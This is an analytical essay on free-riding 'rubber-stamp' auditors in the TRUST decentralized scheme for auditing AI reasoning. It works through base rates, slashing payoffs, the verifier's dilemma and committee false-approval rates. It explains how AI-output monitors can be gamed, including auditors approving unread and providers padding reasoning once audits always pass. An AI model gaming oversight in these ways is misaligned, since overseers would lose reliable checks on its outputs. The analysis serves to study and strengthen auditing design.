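# Rubber-stamp auditors: free-riding in decentralized auditing of AI outputs

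## Why approving everything looks accurate

Decentralized auditing is a proposed way to check an AI model's reasoning, in which a network pays many independent auditors to judge it rather than relying on a single one. Most of what a language model writes while reasoning is correct, so a rubber-stamp auditor, who approves every piece of it unread, will be right most of the time. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a network that cuts a model's written reasoning into small segments and pays programs, language models and people to vote on each one. The paper puts the share of correct segments at 70% to 85%, depending on how complex the task is. A rubber-stamp auditor's accuracy equals this share, called the base rate (b).

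Huang and colleagues give no citation or data for the 70–85% range. Their main experiment used 200 samples with step-by-step labels, which could have supported it, but they report how often various auditing methods judged those samples correctly, not how many of the steps were correct. The range is therefore a rule of thumb, though other researchers' datasets allow a rough check.

### What step-by-step labels show

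The 200 samples come from MMLU-Pro-CoT-Train (Labeled), a dataset that Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built in *VersaPRM* to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, with or without scoring the final answer. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write 16 solutions to each of 5,750 college-level multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, then used the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to look for the first bad step in each solution. They labeled the steps before the bad one positive and the bad one negative, and discarded everything after it.

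Of the remaining 487,380 steps, 440,217 (90.3%) are labeled "correct", a share above the top of the TRUST range. But only 36,935 of the 84,098 solutions (43.9%) have no bad step.

The 90.3% probably overstates how often the small model's steps are correct, because the discarded steps are the ones that come after a mistake. If each flawed solution lost one step, and that step is counted as flawed too, the share of correct steps drops to 82%. With two lost steps per flawed solution it is 76%, and with three it is 70%. This stricter count gives a range very close to TRUST's, although Huang and colleagues don't derive their range that way and the match may be a coincidence.

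The labels that Huang and colleagues describe as ground truth are a language model's judgments. The model was given the right answer, and its instructions defined a bad step broadly enough to include steps that are off-topic or merely hard to verify. Zeng and colleagues checked a sample by hand and agreed with 83% of the "fully correct" verdicts and 70% of the "contains an error" verdicts. They estimate that about 75% of the solutions have the right label. The labels also depended heavily on what the model was given. Without the definitions and the answer, agreement on the "fully correct" group fell from 83% to 7%.

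TRUST's headline result is an audit accuracy of 72.4%. If that is accuracy per step, and the 200 samples resemble the full dataset, an auditor who approved everything would have scored about 90%, beating TRUST by 18 points. If it is accuracy per solution, the same auditor would have scored about 44%. Huang and colleagues say they evaluate at both levels, but their results table has no note on which one it shows.

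PRM800K, an early and much larger set with human labels, can't settle the base rate either. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) reports that the filtered set has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to maths problems, from labellers who had to agree with reference labels at least 75% of the time in a screening test. About 95% of the data comes from a second phase, in which, according to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), the researchers ranked candidate solutions with their current reward model and sent the most convincing wrong ones to the labellers. Those solutions still contain many correct steps, but because they were selected for being wrong, their share of correct steps is weak evidence about an auditor's ordinary queue.

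*ProcessBench* (2024) contains 3,400 maths solutions, mostly to competition and Olympiad problems. Human annotators marked the errors, and a model under test must find the earliest wrong step or confirm that there is none, as *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) explains. Among the 1,700 solutions that reach the right final answer, the share containing a flawed step is 3.5% in the easiest of the four subsets, 18.8% in the next, 32.2% in OlympiadBench and 51.8% in Omni-MATH.

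These figures are shares of solutions, so they aren't directly comparable with the 70–85%. As a rough conversion, if every solution had ten steps and errors were independent, the four figures would correspond to per-step base rates of 99.6%, 97.9%, 96.2% and 93.0%. Even the hardest subset is well above TRUST's range, partly because the statistic excludes every solution with a wrong answer. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the framework, reports a comparable figure from its experiments, in which 27% to 38% of model outputs reached the correct answer through wrong reasoning.

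Newer datasets mostly show how much the base rate depends on what counts as an error. *GRACE* (2026) extends step labels to reasoning over a given text, where errors concern meaning and are often ambiguous. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels proof steps using Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs. It marks the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it damages the solution. Over three training checkpoints, the LeanPRM verifier placed 158, then 236, then 379 flags earlier than ProcessBench's reference step. The paper suggests that the difference in convention explains most of the verifier's gap on ProcessBench, but it doesn't test this directly. In one example, a step that uses a true fact about divisibility is labeled an error because its Lean translation named a library lemma in a form the installed library rejects.

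Automatic labels also contain ordinary mistakes. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), a manual check of 450 step labels led to 46 corrections (10.2%). Noise of that size matters a lot when errors are rare. If 90% of steps are correct and one label in ten is wrong at random, only 82% of steps will be labeled correct.

A range of 70–85% is plausible for some tasks and some ways of dividing up the reasoning, but 90% or more is just as defensible.

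### One hundred segments

If 80 of 100 segments are correct and 20 are flawed, a rubber-stamp auditor who approves them all is right 80 times. An honest auditor checks each segment and votes as the check suggests. With the 30% error rate that Huang and colleagues assume for human auditors, the honest auditor is right 70 times. If the mistakes are spread evenly, this auditor approves 56 of the 80 correct segments and rejects 14 of the 20 flawed ones.

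| | Rubber-stamp auditor | Honest auditor, 30% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct segments approved, of 80 | 80 | 56 |
| Flawed segments rejected, of 20 | 0 | 14 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Catch rate | 0% | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 70% |

On accuracy, the auditor who did nothing wins by ten points. The reason is that accuracy is a weighted average:

accuracy = b × (share of correct segments approved) + (1 − b) × (share of flawed segments rejected)

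The second share is the catch rate, which is what users of the network pay for. When b is 80%, the catch rate has only a fifth of the weight. A rubber-stamp auditor catches nothing but still scores 80%, because it gets full credit for the other share.

Balanced accuracy is the unweighted mean of accuracy on correct segments and accuracy on flawed ones, so a rubber-stamp auditor scores 50% whatever the base rate. Auditors who toss a coin or reject everything also score 50%, while the honest auditor still scores 70%.

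The rubber-stamp auditor is more accurate than the honest auditor whenever b exceeds 1 − ε, where ε is the honest auditor's error rate. For ε = 0.30, the two are equally accurate at b = 70%, the bottom of TRUST's range. Everywhere else in that range, the rubber-stamp auditor is more accurate without reading the segments, by up to 15 points.

Huang and colleagues assume that language-model auditors have an error rate of about 5%. An auditor that good is more accurate than blanket approval until b passes 95%. But the assumption looks optimistic given their own experiment, in which the single models tested as auditors scored between 52.1% and 67.7% with no corrupted votes.

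In this example, the honest auditor also rejected 24 segments that were fine, out of 38 rejections in total. Someone who looked only at the votes would see an auditor who keeps objecting to good work, next to a colleague who almost never seems to be wrong.

Catch rate and balanced accuracy would expose the difference at once, but computing either requires knowing which segments are flawed, which is what the auditors are supposed to find out. TRUST gives each segment to a committee of several auditors, so the network can instead observe whether a vote agreed with the committee's combined verdict, or consensus, and it pays auditors for that agreement.

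### What moves the base rate

Of the factors that affect the base rate of valid outputs, task difficulty has the clearest evidence. In *ProcessBench*, the share of right-answer solutions with a flawed step is nearly fifteen times as high in the hardest subset as in the easiest. A network that audits school arithmetic would have a base rate close to 100%, so its rubber-stamp auditors would look very accurate.

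How the network splits the reasoning into segments matters about as much. A segment is correct only if everything in it is correct, so longer segments are flawed more often. If 90.3% of steps are correct, as in Zeng and colleagues, and errors fall independently, then 81.5% of two-step segments and 73.6% of three-step segments are correct. Real errors tend to cluster, which would make the drop smaller. Huang and colleagues tried variants of their method with segments of two sentences and of five to seven sentences, so a designer might well choose segment lengths that differ this much.

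The 2025 TRUST appendix has an example of steps that follow a first error, although Huang and colleagues use it for another purpose. Alec wants 45 votes from a class of 60. Thirty classmates have promised him their votes, five more are thinking about it, and a fifth of the remaining 25 decide to vote for him after he changes his flyers. One model adds 30, 5 and 5 and concludes that he needs 5 more votes. Another adds only 30 and 5 and concludes that he needs 10.

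Suppose the first model is right. The second model's solution has 15 segments and makes one mistake, leaving out the five students who were leaning towards Alec. Two segments state the wrong total and three more rely on it. The base rate for the solution is 93% if an annotator counts only the first of these five segments as flawed, and 67% if the annotator counts them all. Seven of the solution's segments are bare sums, all correct (such as 30 + 5 = 35), so a program that checks arithmetic would approve all seven.

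Researchers differ on how to judge steps that follow an error. In the 2026 version of TRUST, Huang and colleagues automatically mark segments that depend on a failed one as invalid, without having auditors judge them separately. In *BioPRM* (2026), a dataset of laboratory protocols, an earlier error doesn't automatically make an unchanged later step wrong. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) turns each step into a free-standing logical inference and tests its validity with Z3, an automated logic solver, so a step that reasons validly from a false premise can pass.

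TRUST sends simple calculations to programs, which have no motive to skip the work, so the base rate that matters for rubber-stamping is the one among the remaining segments. In the Alec example, programs get 8 of the 15 segments. The 2026 version puts their expected share at 60–70% of the volume, with 25–35% going to language models and 5–10% to people. Say programs take 65 of our 100 segments and those contain 5 of the 20 errors. The other 35 segments then contain 15 errors, so the base rate among them is 57%, and blanket approval does worse than the honest auditor's 70%.

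Human auditors could also face a lower error rate. People in TRUST audit goal statements as well as hard steps, and a goal statement is rarely wrong because it often does little more than repeat the question. Huang and colleagues give one range for all segments together, so the base rate for human auditors is unknown.

Better models should raise the base rate, which makes the accuracy problem worse. At b = 95%, a rubber-stamp auditor scores 95% and the honest auditor still scores 70%. Per 100 segments, the honest auditor catches 3.5 errors on average and wrongly rejects 28.5 good segments. Accuracy also barely depends on the catch rate. If the honest auditor caught no errors but treated correct segments as before, its accuracy would fall by only 3.5 points.

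The remaining errors may also be harder to see, since a better model presumably stops making obvious ones first. This has some indirect support. Flawed steps occur in hard problems, and *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* reports that process reward models that do reasonably well on standard maths sets generally fail to generalize to the harder problems in ProcessBench.

A constructed medical case in the 2026 TRUST paper illustrates such errors. A model calculates a patient's stroke-risk score and gets the correct total of 2, but makes four mistakes on the way. In one, it infers high blood pressure from a kidney test, although the clinical note states the diagnosis outright. In another, it skips a rule. Auditors can't catch that by checking individual segments, however carefully, because there is no segment to reject. A third "mistake" is only that the model assessed two rules together,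 correctly, which stricter and looser labelling conventions would surely score differently.

It is not certain how far better models have raised the base rate. In ProcessBench, the rate of flawed steps behind right answers depended on the difficulty of the problem, and no model had a notably higher rate than the others. People also tend to give stronger models harder work, which lowers the base rate again. The step-level figures here don't cover the frontier models of 2026. The 90.3% comes from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and ProcessBench used models from 2024 or earlier.

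## What an auditor earns by approving everything

TRUST pays auditors by the vote. If the network scores a vote as correct, the auditor receives a reward R. If it scores the vote as wrong, it may take a penalty P out of the auditor's stake, which is a deposit the auditor put up to take part. Otherwise a wrong vote earns nothing. The chance of losing the penalty (the slashing chance) falls as the auditor's reputation score r rises from 0 to 1:

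slashing chance = pmin + (pmax − pmin) × (1 − r)

Both versions of the framework illustrate the rule with R = 6, P = 8, pmin = 0.2 and pmax = 0.5. With these numbers, an auditor with a perfect reputation loses 8 on one wrong vote in five, and an auditor with zero reputation loses 8 on one in two.

The calculations below score votes against the truth rather than the committee's consensus, to separate the effect of the payment rule from the effect of other members' votes.

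### Pay per segment

The reputation score is a running average of how often an auditor's recent votes were right, so in the long run it hovers around the auditor's accuracy, a. Putting a in place of r gives the expected pay per segment:

expected pay = a × R − (1 − a) × P × [pmin + (pmax − pmin) × (1 − a)]

Accuracy is the only property of the auditor in this formula, and higher accuracy always means higher pay. Before any cost of checking, a rubber-stamp auditor therefore earns more than an honest one whenever the base rate b exceeds 1 − ε, because it is then the more accurate of the two.

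If b = 80%, a rubber-stamp auditor's chance of being slashed is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.26, so its expected pay is 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 8 × 0.26 = 4.38. An honest auditor with a 30% error rate has a 0.29 chance of being slashed and expected pay of 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 8 × 0.29 = 3.50. Huang and colleagues don't calculate a rubber-stamp auditor's pay. The figures in the table below are calculated from their rule, with b = 80% and nothing deducted for effort. The last column uses a higher pmin, discussed below.

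| Auditor | Accuracy | Pay, pmin = 0.20 | Pay, pmin = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 5% error rate | 95% | 5.61 | 5.56 |
| Rubber-stamp | 80% | 4.38 | 4.19 |
| Honest, 30% error rate | 70% | 3.50 | 3.25 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| Rejects everything | 20% | −1.62 | −1.81 |
| Always votes wrongly | 0% | −4.00 | −4.00 |

The papers put the honest auditor's pay at 3.0 rather than 3.50 because they use the highest chance of slashing, which applies at a reputation of zero. The 2026 version describes 3.0 as the pay of an honest auditor with a high reputation, but that looks like a mistake, since the pay at a perfect reputation would be 3.72.

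The 2025 paper plots simulated earnings for honest, guessing and malicious auditors, and reports that the guessers steadily lose money. With the worked example's values of R = 6 and P = 8, guessers should profit, because an auditor who is right half the time earns 3 per segment in rewards on average and loses at most 2 in penalties, even with a reputation of zero. The plot's caption lists the error rates but not the reward or penalty, so the simulation may have used harsher settings. The text doesn't mention an auditor who approves everything.

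The same paper says elsewhere that rubber-stamping stays profitable until the auditor's reputation has fallen to a critically low level. In the worked example, it stays profitable at every reputation level. Even at a reputation of zero, a rubber-stamp auditor earns 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 8 × 0.5 = 4.0 per segment, more than the 3.72 that an honest auditor with a 30% error rate would earn with a perfect reputation.

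### The cost of checking

An auditor who approves a segment without checking it saves nearly all the time or computing power that checking takes. Huang and colleagues call their payoffs "net" but don't subtract anything for this work, so an auditor gets the same pay for the same vote whether or not the segment was read.

Omitting the cost of checking hardly matters for an honest auditor with a 30% error rate, who already earns 0.88 less than the rubber-stamp auditor. It matters a lot at a 5% error rate, where the honest auditor earns 5.61 and the rubber-stamp auditor earns 4.38. Checking is then worth doing only if it costs less than 1.23 per segment, about a fifth of the reward.

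Whether 1.23 is a lot depends on the currency of R, which the 2026 version never states. If R is six dollars, a check by a language model, priced at 1 to 10 cents, costs far less than $1.23. A check by a human expert, priced at $1 to $10, costs more than that over nearly the whole range, so most experts would do better to approve everything, even if they had the 5% error rate that TRUST expects only of language models. The dollar figures may instead be prices that customers pay, which would make them a poor guide to the auditor's own costs. A network would also probably pay less for a language model's vote than for an expert's, in which case the threshold to use would be a fifth of each reward rather than a fixed $1.23.

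TRUST assumes that its language-model auditors never behave adversarially, and it keeps reputation scores only for human auditors. But people own those models, put up stakes for them and pay for the hardware. An owner can submit approvals without running the model.

A rubber-stamp auditor can also vote on more segments than an honest one. The worked example has an auditor voting on 60 segments an hour for 24 hours. The same paper puts a human check at 60 to 300 seconds, so an honest human could check 12 to 60 segments an hour and would earn between 42 and 210. A rubber-stamp auditor can sustain 60 an hour indefinitely and would earn 263. The gap in practice depends on how many segments the network assigns to each auditor, since it draws committees at random, weighted by stake, from the auditors who are available.

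One of the 2025 paper's ideas for reducing delays would favor auditors who approve without reading. The network would assign more auditors to a segment than it needs, accept the first valid votes to arrive and discard the rest. An auditor who doesn't read the segment will nearly always be among the first. The paper presents the idea as a way to trade some duplicated work for speed, and doesn't discuss which auditors would vote first.

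Routing has the opposite effect. In the earlier example, sending simple calculations to programs cut the base rate among the other segments to 57%. At that rate, a rubber-stamp auditor earns 2.30 per segment, while the honest auditor with a 30% error rate still earns 3.50. Checking is then worth up to 1.20 per segment, with the same reward and penalty.

### When the honest vote is the wrong bet

Reading the segment also doesn't help the noisy honest auditor. In the earlier example of 100 segments, only 14 of this auditor's 38 rejections were right, so a segment that looks flawed to this auditor still has a 63% chance of being correct.

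Suppose an auditor has already read a segment that looks wrong and now has to vote. Rejecting it will be right 37% of the time and approving it 63% of the time, so an auditor who wants to be paid should approve. The same is more obviously true of segments that look fine. Since this auditor should approve whatever the check finds, there is no reason to do the check.

An auditor with a 5% error rate flags 23 segments, 19 of them correctly, so an apparent error is real 83% of the time and rejecting is the better bet. The threshold is again b = 1 − ε. An auditor paid for being right should follow the result of any check they make when b is below this threshold, and approve everything when b is above it.

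This assumes that the auditor is equally sure about every segment, but real people aren't. A person who misjudges 30% of segments may still be certain about a few blatant errors, and could earn more than a rubber-stamp auditor by rejecting only those and approving everything else.

### Why a larger penalty doesn't help

The obvious response is to punish wrong votes harder. Let K be the expected penalty for a wrong vote, meaning P times the slashing chance. To keep the algebra simple, give every auditor the same K. The rubber-stamp auditor then earns bR − (1 − b)K, and the honest auditor earns (1 − ε)R − εK minus the cost of checking, c. Subtracting one from the other, honest checking pays better only if

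(1 − ε − b) × (R + K) > c

With ε = 0.30 and b = 0.80, the first bracket is −0.10. The left side is negative whatever R and K are, and raising either makes it more negative. The rubber-stamp auditor makes fewer mistakes, so it earns more in rewards and pays less in penalties.

A designer might settle for making rubber-stamping unprofitable. With R = 6, that takes an expected penalty above 24 per wrong vote, since 0.8 × 6 = 0.2 × 24. But the honest auditor starts losing money above 14, since 0.7 × 6 = 0.3 × 14. For any expected penalty between 14 and 24, rubber-stamp auditors make a profit and honest ones lose money. Above 24, both lose money and should leave.

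With the example's slashing chances, the honest auditor breaks even at a penalty P of about 48 and the rubber-stamp auditor at about 92. At P = 60, the honest auditor loses 1.02 per segment and the rubber-stamp auditor gains 1.68.

A large penalty works if honest auditors are accurate. An auditor with a 5% error rate can bear an expected penalty of up to 114 per wrong vote, so anything between 24 and 114 makes rubber-stamping unprofitable and leaves careful auditors with a profit, as long as checking costs little enough. But this requires auditors to beat the base rate, and under TRUST's own assumptions its human auditors don't.

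### What the Safety-Profitability Theorem covers

Huang and colleagues claim that honest auditors profit and malicious ones lose. They base this on a theorem they prove, the Safety-Profitability Theorem, which gives three guarantees for a network that runs for a fixed period, provided that the designer chooses suitable settings.

The promise about safety is that the probability of any failed audit during the period stays below a chosen target. It requires the expected number of correct committee verdicts to be far enough above the threshold for passing a whole reasoning trace, which is the model's full written reasoning on one question. The promise to honest auditors is that they will almost certainly end the period with a profit, which requires

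R > [ε / (1 − ε)] × P × pmax

For the worked example the right side is 1.71, and R is 6. The third promise is that a malicious auditor loses at least δP per segment on average, where δ is a number the designer picks. This requires

pmin ≥ δ / (1 − α), with α = P × pmax / (R + P × pmax)

Over 24 hours in the worked example, an honest auditor's chance of ending without a profit is at most about e^−204, and a malicious auditor's chance of breaking even is at most about e^−64.

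The proof defines a malicious auditor as one who always votes wrongly. This definition is odd, because an auditor has to know the right answer every time to vote wrongly every time. It would have to do all the work of an excellent honest auditor and then report the opposite. A rubber-stamp auditor does no work and is wrong only on the flawed segments, so the losses proved for malicious auditors don't apply to it.

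The guarantee of profit for honest auditors also applies to a rubber-stamp auditor, because the only property of the auditor in its formula is the error rate, which for a rubber-stamp auditor is 1 − b. Replacing the honest auditor's 30% error rate with the rubber-stamp auditor's 20% lowers the required reward from 1.71 to 1.00, and the bound on the chance of ending the day without a profit from e^−204 to about e^−423. If errors are independent across segments, as the theorem assumes, the rubber-stamp auditor has a stronger guarantee of profit than the honest auditor.

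The quantity α supports the same point. Huang and colleagues give only its formula, but it equals the accuracy at which an auditor with zero reputation breaks even. In the worked example α is 40%, so an auditor who is right more often than that makes money at any reputation. At b = 80%, an auditor who approves everything is right twice that often.

The safety promise also has a gap, because its probability of a failed audit doesn't measure how often rubber-stamping lets a flawed trace pass. The 2026 version describes a failed audit as a valid trace that doesn't pass. An auditor who approves everything never causes that kind of failure and makes it rarer.

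The 2026 version also corrects a mistake in the original settings. With δ = 0.2, the third condition requires a pmin of at least 0.33, but the 2025 example used 0.2. Huang and colleagues raise it to 0.35. This changes little for an auditor who always votes wrongly, because the condition is stricter than the proof requires and a pmin of 0.2 already produces the promised average loss of 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 per segment.

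The correction slightly backfires by widening the rubber-stamp auditor's lead over the honest auditor with a 30% error rate from 0.88 to 0.94 per segment. The honest auditor loses 0.25 per segment and the rubber-stamp auditor 0.19, because higher penalties take more from the auditor with more wrong votes. Careful auditors benefit a little. With a 5% error rate, checking is worthwhile up to a cost of about 1.37, compared with 1.23 before the correction.

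Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries might adapt, and list three defences: reputation scores that penalize inconsistent behaviour, secret voting, and random assignment of auditors. None of these is aimed at an auditor that approves everything, because such an auditor is consistent, doesn't need to see anyone else's vote, and can approve any segment it is assigned.

### The verifier's dilemma

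Blockchain researchers met this problem well before anyone proposed using a blockchain to audit AI reasoning. In 2015, Loi Luu and co-authors described the verifier's dilemma in Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs as well as recording payments. Participants called miners compete to add blocks of transactions and are supposed to check one another's blocks. When a block's programs take a lot of computing to check, a miner who skips the check gets a head start on the next block, so rational miners are tempted to accept blocks they haven't verified.

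Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) formalize the dilemma as a theorem in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*. They consider a market for training neural networks. A prover trains a network for a reward, saves its state at regular intervals and publishes a fingerprint of each saved state. A verifier then reruns randomly chosen stages of the training and compares the results.

Verifiers can be honest, lazy or malicious. A lazy verifier reports a result without checking, and a malicious one checks and then reports a different result. A rubber-stamp auditor is a lazy verifier, and TRUST's theorem covers only the honest and malicious types.

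If the system deters cheating, no rational prover cheats. Checking then never finds anything, so a rational verifier skips the work and reports success. But if verifiers stop checking, nothing deters provers from cheating.

Zhao and colleagues prove that if verifiers report only "success" or "fail", and honest checking has any cost, no payment rule has a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium in which the prover and the verifiers are all honest. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour, and in a pure-strategy one, nobody chooses at random. If such an honest equilibrium existed, a verifier's check would always come back as "success", because everyone else is honest. The verifier could then report "success" without checking and receive the same payment at a lower cost. Since the verifier would gain by switching, the situation could not be an equilibrium.

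The size of the payment doesn't appear anywhere in this argument. A more generous network pays the lazy verifier more generously too.

Their second result covers the more realistic case where a few provers do cheat. Let M be the cost of training the whole network in T stages, so that rerunning one stage costs M/T. Let v₊ be the most a verifier can earn for finding a cheat, and v₀ the expected pay when the proof passes. Then a verifier's best strategy is to check nothing whenever the share of dishonest proofs is below

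M / [T × (v₊ − v₀)]

Checking loses money when the share of dishonest proofs is below the cost of one check divided by the extra reward for a catch. A verifier who checks anything pays at least the cost of one check, M/T, and can gain at most the extra reward times the chance that there is something to find. If one check costs 1 and a catch earns an extra 100, checking loses money as long as fewer than 1% of proofs are dishonest. The network can lower that threshold to 0.1% by raising the extra reward to 1,000, but any fixed reward leaves some rate of cheating below which verifiers won't check.

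The formula describes the best case for the verifier, in which one check exposes any cheat. If a cheating prover fakes only a tenth of the stages, a single random check has a one in ten chance of finding the fraud. With a bounty of 100, the first check then pays only if more than 10% of proofs are dishonest.

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues test the dilemma numerically by computing one verifier's earnings when the other four on the committee are honest, a simple majority vote decides the rewards, and the expected reward is twice the cost of checking all 50 assigned stages. They vary the share of honest proofs from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 points, and assume that dishonest provers train 90% of the stages properly. When every proof is honest, the verifier earns most by accepting without checking.

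When a substantial share of proofs is dishonest, the verifier should do some of the work but not all of it. Zhao and colleagues call this behaviour "partially lazy". Checking 20 to 30 of the 50 stages finds most cheats. If a tenth of the stages are fake, 20 random checks expose the fraud 88% of the time, 30 checks 96% and 50 checks 99.5%, so the last 20 checks take 40% of the effort and add less than four points. The appendix calculates what a rational verifier should do and isn't evidence of how people behave, but it suggests that a network that looked only for auditors doing nothing would miss a good deal of skimping.

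### Cheating responds to checking, but model errors don't

The theorem doesn't apply directly to TRUST. As in the theorem, TRUST's auditors vote only "pass" or "fail", and checking costs them something. But the theorem assumes that an honest prover never produces anything flawed, whereas a language model makes mistakes without intending to cheat. At b = 80%, an auditor who checks will regularly find errors even if everyone is honest, so there is something to gain from checking.

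The next table shows the difference between an honest auditor's long-run pay and a rubber-stamp auditor's under TRUST's example settings (with pmin = 0.2). Checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than this difference.

| Base rate | Honest, no errors | Honest, 5% error rate | Honest, 30% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.50 | 2.11 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 1.62 | 1.23 | −0.88 |
| 90% | 0.78 | 0.40 | −1.71 |
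| 95% | 0.39 | 0.00 | −2.11 |
| 99% | 0.08 | −0.31 | −2.42 |

When 99% of outputs are correct, even a flawless auditor earns just 0.08 more than one who approves everything, out of a reward of 6. As models improve, TRUST approaches the situation in the theorem, where there are no errors left to find. If the auditor makes mistakes, the gain from checking disappears much sooner.

The consequences of not checking depend on where the errors come from. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which errors would be deliberate. A participant runs a machine-learning model, posts the result on a blockchain and puts up a stake. The system treats the result as valid unless someone challenges it within a set period. A challenger reruns the model. If the results differ, the two parties compare the state of the computation at its midpoint, then at the midpoint of the half containing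 the disagreement, and so on until they isolate a single instruction. This search takes about 30 rounds for a computation of a billion instructions. A program on the blockchain then runs that instruction and settles the dispute.

One honest challenger is enough to correct a false result, which is a much weaker requirement than an honest committee, but somebody still has to rerun the model. Conway and colleagues expect that with the right incentives, results will ordinarily be correct and disputes won't occur. Rerunning the model then looks like a waste, which they recognize as a verifier's dilemma that needs its own incentive mechanism. Zhao and colleagues classify opML as having a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which submitters choose at random whether to cheat and verifiers choose at random whether to check. A few submitters cheat, and that gives verifiers a reason to check. They add that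 opML's fixed penalty stops working as the share of cheats approaches zero.

A simplified game with invented numbers shows how such an equilibrium works. A submitter who cheats saves 10 if undetected and loses a stake of 90 if caught. Checking costs the verifier 1, and catching a cheat earns the verifier 20. Each cell gives the submitter's payoff relative to honest work, then the verifier's.

| | Verifier checks | Verifier doesn't check |
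|---|---|---|
| Submitter is honest | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Submitter cheats | −90, 19 | 10, 0 |

No cell is stable. If the submitter is honest, the verifier stops checking, so the submitter starts to cheat. Checking then becomes worthwhile again, and the submitter goes back to being honest. In the only equilibrium, each side is indifferent between its two options. The verifier is indifferent when the submitter cheats 5% of the time, because 5% of 20 equals the cost of a check. The submitter is indifferent when the verifier checks 10% of the time, because 10% of 90 equals 90% of 10. At this equilibrium, 4.5% of all results (90% of 5%) are false and go unchallenged.

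Raising the submitter's stake doesn't help here either. With a stake of 990, the verifier has to check only 1% of the time to keep the submitter indifferent, and the submitter still cheats 5% of the time. Unchallenged false results rise to 4.95%. To reduce cheating, the network has to make checking cheaper or catches more lucrative. Doubling the reward for a catch to 40 cuts the cheating rate to 2.5%. (If the verifier's reward comes out of the submitter's stake, a larger stake can do this indirectly.)

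If the cheating submitter is replaced by an honest one whose model gets 3% of results wrong, and the verifier's payoffs stay the same, a perfect check gains 3% of 20, or 0.6, and still costs 1, so nobody checks. A strategic submitter would then cheat more often, and once cheating reached 5%, verifiers would start checking again. A language model's error rate doesn't depend on whether anyone is checking, so it stays at 3% and verifiers still have no incentive to check.

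The absence of this feedback is partly good news, since errors don't multiply because auditors have stopped reading. It also means that checking can be stable in a way the theorem rules out for honest provers. With a 20% error rate, a perfect check would gain 4 and cost 1, however many errors the auditors caught. But if checking is unprofitable, errors won't increase to make it profitable again. The network would have to [plant errors](#) itself or change what it pays for.

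The two kinds of error aren't always distinct. The provider that submits reasoning for audit chooses which model to run and how much to spend on it, and it may notice that its audits always pass. In the medical example in the 2026 version of TRUST, the flawed reasoning used more tokens (the units of text used for billing) than the sound reasoning, so the hospital paid more for it. A provider that expected auditors to approve everything could switch to a cheaper model or pad its reasoning, and the base rate would fall because nobody was checking. Checking would then become more worthwhile again, but only for auditors accurate enough to beat the new base rate.

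## How missed errors rise with the share of rubber-stampers

TRUST assigns each segment to a committee, so careful auditors can usually outvote a single rubber-stamper who approves a flawed segment. This protection weakens as the share of rubber-stampers rises, and the number of missed errors grows faster than that share.

### The false approval rate

Let φ (phi) be the share of rubber-stampers in the pool from which the network draws its committees. Rubber-stampers approve every flawed segment, and honest auditors approve one by mistake with probability ε. The chance that a randomly drawn auditor approves a flawed segment is therefore

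v = φ + (1 − φ) × ε

If auditors make their mistakes independently, the number of approvals follows a binomial distribution. The false approval rate is the chance that a flawed segment gets enough approvals to pass. For five auditors and a simple majority, that means three, four or five approvals:

false approval rate = 10v³(1 − v)² + 5v⁴(1 − v) + v⁵

The first term is the probability of exactly three approvals, and 10 is the number of ways to pick three auditors out of five. For correct segments the calculation is the same, except that an honest auditor approves with probability 1 − ε. The table uses ε = 0.30 and a base rate of 80%.

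| Rubber-stampers (φ) | Flawed segments approved | Correct segments approved | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.3% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| 10% | 26.7% | 87.4% | 84.6% |
| 15% | 32.6% | 89.1% | 84.8% |
| 20% | 38.9% | 90.7% | 84.8% |
| 30% | 51.9% | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The false approval rate doubles when 15% of auditors are rubber-stampers and more than triples at 30%. In the 2025 paper, Huang and colleagues write that the rate "can nearly double" when a significant fraction of auditors rubber-stamp. They report no experiment or calculation to support this, and don't give the fraction or the committee size. The binomial formula shows that their claim is plausible and, if anything, too mild, since 15% isn't a very large fraction.

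Missed errors rise much more steeply when honest auditors are accurate. With the 5% error rate that TRUST assumes for language models, a committee with no rubber-stampers approves only 0.12% of flawed segments. That rate doubles when 1.4% of auditors are rubber-stampers, and at φ = 20% it reaches 9.3%, about 80 times the original rate.

Larger committees help less when some auditors are rubber-stampers. Huang and colleagues prove that a committee's chance of a wrong majority shrinks exponentially with its size, provided that each auditor errs independently and less than half the time. With 21 auditors and ε = 0.30, an honest committee approves 2.6% of flawed segments. If a fifth of the auditors are rubber-stampers, it approves 28.8%, compared with 39% for a committee a quarter of the size. At φ = 30%, the larger committee does slightly worse than the smaller one (53.7% compared with 51.9%),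 because the average auditor is more likely to approve a flawed segment than to reject it.

### What overall accuracy hides

As φ goes from 0 to 20%, accuracy (the last column of the table) rises slightly, from 83.7% to 84.8%, even though the committee misses more than twice as many errors. Accuracy doesn't fall below its starting point until about 38% of auditors are rubber-stampers, when the committee approves 62% of flawed segments.

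Rubber-stampers also prevent some good segments from being wrongly rejected. Out of 100 segments, an honest committee rejects 13.0 good ones and approves 3.3 flawed ones. With φ = 20%, the committee rejects 7.5 good ones and approves 7.8 flawed ones. The total number of mistakes falls by one, but just over half are now approvals of flawed segments, which the network exists to prevent. Among the approved segments that customers rely on, the flawed share rises from 4.6% to 9.7%.

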